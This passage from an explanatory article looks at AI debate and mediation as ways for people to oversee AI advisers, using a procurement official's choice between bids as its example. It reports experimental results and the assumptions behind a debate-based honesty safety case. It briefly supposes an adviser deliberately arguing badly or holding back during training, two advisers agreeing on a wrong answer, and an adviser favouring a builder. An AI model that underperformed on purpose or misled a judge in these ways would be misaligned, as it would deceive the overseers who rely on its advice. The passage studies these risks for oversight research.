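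Most of that improvement came from the advisers, and the judge did little checking. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that the researchers counted. A judge who knew which adviser in each pair was more reliable, and always followed it, would have scored 64.6%. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than mediation.

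Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn of an "agreement trap" in which both settle on a wrong answer. This trap is serious for the official, because two advisers that both favour bid A would agree quickly and she would hear no objection. She would do better to use mediation to find the crux of a disagreement between advisers from different developers. She could then have them debate it in front of her.

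### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that learns honesty through debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, this safety case relies on a reward signal that developers can trust and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

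Kenton and colleagues supply some evidence for the reward signal, but only for mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Their judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning. Because flawed reasoning can reach the right answer, a judge that noticed a flaw might still have had to solve the problem itself, which is work that debate is supposed to spare it. The researchers also expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot on questions of judgment, such as how much flood protection is worth paying for.

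*Convergence* means that training must arrive at the strategies the theory recommends. In the mathematics experiment, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the generator about 40%. At that point the generator was still less accurate than one trained on correct answers, and the critic was still arguing against correct solutions. The researchers could not explain why progress stopped there.

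*Exploration* matters because training can reward only what a model tries. If an adviser never recommends bid B in practice debates, or argues for it badly on purpose, the judge has no good case for B to reward. The generator that was instructed to give wrong answers did not have this problem, because it soon tried right ones. A model that deliberately held back during training would be a much harder test. Kenton and colleagues leave tests of learned misbehaviour to later work.

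Obfuscated arguments remain a problem when the critic can tell that an answer is wrong but cannot find the flaw. The practice questions also have to resemble the ones on which people will later rely on the adviser. An adviser trained on a million debates about mathematics and engineering, with a judge that never erred, could still favor one builder if none of those debates involved a contract that the builder wanted to win.
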